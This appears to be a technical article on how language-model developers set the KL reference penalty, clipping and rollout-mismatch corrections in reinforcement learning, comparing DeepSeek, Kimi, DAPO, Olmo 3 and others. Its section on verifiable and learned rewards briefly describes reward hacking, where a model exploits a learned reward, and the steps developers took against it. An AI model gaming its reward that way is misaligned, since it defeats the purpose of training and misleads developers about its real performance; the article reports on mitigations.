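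The last row is vague because DeepSeek's developers describe the settings for V4's specialist models only as "closely aligned with our prior research". Their earlier runs used different settings, so the description doesn't specify a coefficient or a clipping range.

### Why developers weakened or dropped the reference penalty

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that its developers put the KL penalty in the loss because a penalty in the reward adds up over the tokens of a response, which may discourage long responses. If the average log-ratio is 0.05 per token and β is 0.001, a 1,000-token response loses 0.05 in reward, but a 20,000-token response loses 1.0, the full reward for a correct answer. GRPO's loss averages the penalty over the response's tokens, so the total penalty doesn't grow with length.

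This is a reasonable objection to the placement that performed best in Shah and colleagues' experiments. The responses in those experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, so any problem caused by length would hardly have shown up. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens in R1's first stage and 65,536 late in the training of R1-Zero, the version that skipped supervised fine-tuning.

The developers also expected the policy to move a long way over thousands of updates, so they kept replacing the reference model to balance exploration against stability. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400 steps, each with its own reference. If training had converged in every period, the effect would have been the same as using a fixed reference with a β of about 0.00004. Training won't converge in 400 steps at such a low β, so this calculation overstates how much replacing the reference weakened the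 penalty, but the penalty clearly did little to keep R1-Zero near its starting point.

Other developers removed the penalty entirely. DAPO's developers considered it unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning moves far from its initial distribution. Mistral's developers found that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, and that a reference model wasn't worth the compute it used. Ai2's developers wanted less restricted updates for Olmo 3 and reported that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.

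The policy's divergence despite the KL penalty shows only that the penalty was too small to prevent it. A larger penalty would have kept the policy closer, presumably with less reward, so these developers are in effect claiming that they wanted the policy to diverge.

Developers sometimes drop the KL penalty to save memory rather than to improve learning. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained on two H100 processors, which didn't have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model. Its developers dropped the penalty and kept a clipping rule with a raised upper limit. Their run was small, but in large runs too, a reference model takes memory and computing time that could go to generating more responses.

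### Verifiable and learned rewards

The table partly supports the view that developers drop the reference penalty for verifiable rewards and keep it for learned ones. InstructGPT and DeepSeekMath used learned rewards and had the largest penalty coefficients, while DAPO and Magistral used verifiable rewards and no penalty. DeepSeek varied the penalty's strength by subject in V3.2 and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. For training on human preferences, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a KL penalty against a reference model as the most popular regulariser and reports that most implementations still use one in 2026.

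There are exceptions in both directions. R1-Zero used only rule-based rewards but kept a KL penalty, though the penalty was weak and its reference model was updated during training. Kimi K2.5, Olmo 3 and MiniMax-M1 were all trained partly on rewards assigned by other models and had no reference penalty.

Developers who train on learned rewards with little or no KL penalty have other ways to limit reward hacking. R1's second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. Its developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because they had seen that training on these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking. This amounted to early stopping, which Gao and colleagues had found to work about as well as a KL penalty. Moonshot's developers used several alternative scoring rubrics for Kimi K2.5, so that a response would have to exploit more than one.

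The distinction between the two kinds of reward is also getting less clear. InstructGPT's reward model was frozen, which gave a direct reason to keep the policy near its starting point. In V4, DeepSeek's developers no longer use that kind of reward model. Instead, the model under training also grades responses against written rubrics, and they train its judging and answering together. A judge that changes along with the policy may stay accurate further from the starting point, or the two may drift into the same errors. The V4 report doesn't include a comparison with and without a reference penalty that could show which happens.

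### Distillation after the specialists

V4's developers also replaced the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. They first trained separate specialists with GRPO, for subjects such as mathematics and programming. A single student model then generated its own responses and learned to match the specialists' token probabilities by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

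where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. They used more than ten specialists. The formula is the same as the reference penalty's, but here the divergence is the whole objective, and the frozen models are ones that the student should come to resemble.

Earlier implementations had estimated this divergence from the sampled token and used the result as an advantage. V4's developers found that the noise in this estimate often made training unstable, so they computed the divergence over the full vocabulary. Storing every teacher's probabilities for the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so they stored each teacher's last internal activations and reconstructed the probabilities when needed.

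Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to third-party study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, its developers also trained nine specialists and merged them by distillation. If this approach spreads, the choice of β will matter mainly for the specialists, and how far the final model moves from its starting point will depend largely on the specialists' final policies.

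### How developers limit movement from the rollout policy

Developers have dropped the KL penalty toward a reference model more often than they have dropped limits on how far the policy can move from the one that generated the responses. DAPO, Magistral and Olmo 3 omit the reference penalty but keep PPO clipping with a raised upper limit. GSPO applies clipping to whole responses. DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a mask that removes a response with a negative advantage if the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated it.

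Kimi K2.5 has two controls, and both refer to the rollout policy. The first removes a token's policy gradient whenever the logarithm of its rollout ratio falls outside a fixed interval, whatever the sign of the advantage. This also blocks updates that would bring a token back, which PPO always allows. The second control is a penalty of $\tau(\log\rho_t)^2$, which adds

$$-2\tau\,\log\rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

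to the token's update and so pulls its probability back towards the rollout value. For a token with a ratio of 1.3, the coefficient is about −0.52τ. This is close to the role that the 2017 PPO paper gave to its KL penalty. (The Kimi formula uses the letters α and β for the ends of the interval, so its β isn't a KL coefficient.) Moonshot's developers found the mask essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls.

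DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest exception. Its developers set ε to 10 in the first stage, which, taken literally, allows ratios between −9 and 11. A ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and clipping never blocks the update for a token with a negative advantage. The upper limit can't affect any token with a rollout probability above 1/11, and it lets a token's probability rise from 0.01 to 0.11. The developers warn that a lower ε can cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may cause instability.

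R1's first stage therefore ran with almost no clipping despite making 16 updates per batch. This is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' experiments, in which large drops in the probability of negative-advantage tokens caused the collapse. R1 may have avoided collapse because of its learning rate, its large batches or the weak KL penalty. DeepSeek's later mask for V3.2 targets responses with negative advantages, which suggests that its developers also came to see such responses as a danger.

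MiniMax-M1 is a partial exception, because it caps a token's weight but doesn't stop the token from contributing to the update once the cap is reached. Mistral's developers controlled staleness more directly for Magistral by making one update per batch and limiting how far generation could run ahead of training.

A published clipping range can also have no effect. The distillation method in *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) has clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28, plus a cutoff at a ratio of 3 for negative advantages. But its developers make one update per batch and recompute the old probabilities with the training program, so clipping is, in the words of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), "enabled without taking effect". Readers need the number of updates per batch and the source of the old probabilities to interpret a published range.

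### Reported shares of clipped tokens

Few reports give the share of tokens that clipping removes. Qwen's GSPO paper reports about 0.13% for GRPO and 15% for GSPO. The figures for token-level clipping were also low in smaller experiments, at below 5% in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs and at most 0.2% in Chen and colleagues' runs with random rewards.

GRPO removes individual tokens and GSPO removes whole responses, so the roughly hundredfold gap between the two GSPO figures doesn't mean that GSPO is a hundred times as strict. In a batch of 100 responses with 1,000 tokens each, GRPO at 0.13% removes 130 tokens, which may be scattered over many responses, and the rest of each response still contributes to the update. GSPO at 15% removes about 15 complete responses, or 15,000 tokens. Most of those tokens may have barely changed in probability, but GSPO removes them because the average change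 over their response crossed a very narrow limit.

A token-level gate mostly removes rare tokens with large ratios, which can carry a large part of the gradient, while a response-level gate also removes ordinary tokens, so comparing the share of the gradient's size removed would be fairer than comparing the share of tokens. "Clipped" also has a different meaning in CISPO, where a token over the cap stays in the update at reduced weight.

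The average clipped fraction also depends on the number of updates per batch. If the training program recomputes the old probabilities, the first update on a batch clips nothing. With four updates per batch, an average of 0.13% therefore means about 0.17% over the last three.

### When the generation and training programs disagree

The mismatch between the generation and training programs comes partly from rounding. The two programs split up the work differently, so they may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round after each arithmetic step. They may also use different number formats. Between 16 and 32, BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit of about 20 can move it by up to 0.0625, enough to change a rare token's probability by about 6%.

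The mismatch makes the ratio volatile for unlikely tokens, but Qi and colleagues found that the total variation distance stayed much more stable. If an error adds 0.3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001, the ratio becomes 1.35, enough to exceed PPO's usual upper limit, although the probability rises by only 0.00035. The same error on a token with a probability of 0.99 raises its probability by more, 0.0026, but gives a ratio of only 1.003.

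The ratio between the current policy in the training program and the policy that really generated the token has two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{roll}}^{\text{gen}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{roll}}^{\text{train}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{roll}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{roll}}^{\text{gen}}}.$$

The first factor comes from learning and the second from the software. Suppose the generation program gave a token a probability of 0.0010, the training program gives it 0.0013 with the same parameters, and after a few updates the current policy gives it 0.0014. The learning factor is 1.08 and the software factor is 1.3, so their product, the full ratio, is 1.4. Code that recomputes the old probabilities gets a ratio of 1.08, and the token still contributes to the gradient. Code that uses the recorded probabilities gets 1.4, and clipping removes the token's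 gradient if the advantage is positive.

Ai2's developers multiplied each token's update in Olmo 3 by the second factor, up to a cap, to correct for the software mismatch. DeepSeek's developers measured V3.2's divergence from the recorded probabilities, so their mask accounts for the effects of both learning and software. Moonshot's developers cited the mismatch as a reason for Kimi K2.5's mask.

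Other remedies reduce the mismatch between the training and generation programs. MiniMax's developers traced much of M1's mismatch to the final layer and computed that layer in a 32-bit format. For mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek's developers made the training program use the same subnetworks that the generation program had used. V4 generates responses with some of its weights stored in four bits, and the training program rounds its copy of those weights to the same values before each computation. The developers did this mainly for speed and consistency with the deployed model, but it also removes one source of mismatch.

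The sampling method can also cause a mismatch. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the discarded tokens held 5% of the probability, the remaining ones are about 5% more likely than the training program assumes. For V3.2, DeepSeek's developers saved the list of permitted tokens during sampling and applied it during training.

V4's developers point out that restarting interrupted responses from scratch gives a batch a larger share of short responses than the policy normally writes, because short responses are more likely to finish. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per 1,000 tokens, 99% of 1,000-token responses finish on the first attempt but only 74% of 30,000-token responses do. This bias doesn't show up in any token's ratio, because each token's recorded probability is still correct. To avoid it, the developers save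 every token as the model generates it and, after an interruption, resume from the last saved token.

### Limits of the developers' evidence

DAPO's developers came closer than most to isolating the effect of one setting. They started from a basic GRPO run that scored 30 points on AIME 2024, added their changes one after another, and reached 50. Raising the upper clipping limit took the score from 36 to 38, though the gain might have been different at another point in the sequence. Removing the KL penalty wasn't one of the steps. Magistral's developers, by contrast, changed the penalty, the clipping range and the normalisation of advantages together.

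Developers also change settings during a run. R1-Zero's accuracy and response length jumped at about step 8,200, when its developers doubled the maximum response length. The higher limit probably caused the jump, which β and ε alone would not explain.

The reports also leave out most failures. A developer whose run collapsed without a reference penalty has little reason to publish the settings, so the published successes don't show how often training without the penalty works. OpenAI published InstructGPT's settings in 2022, but the leading closed laboratories now publish little about how they train their strongest models. The later rows of the table come from developers that release model weights or training code, and practice elsewhere may differ.
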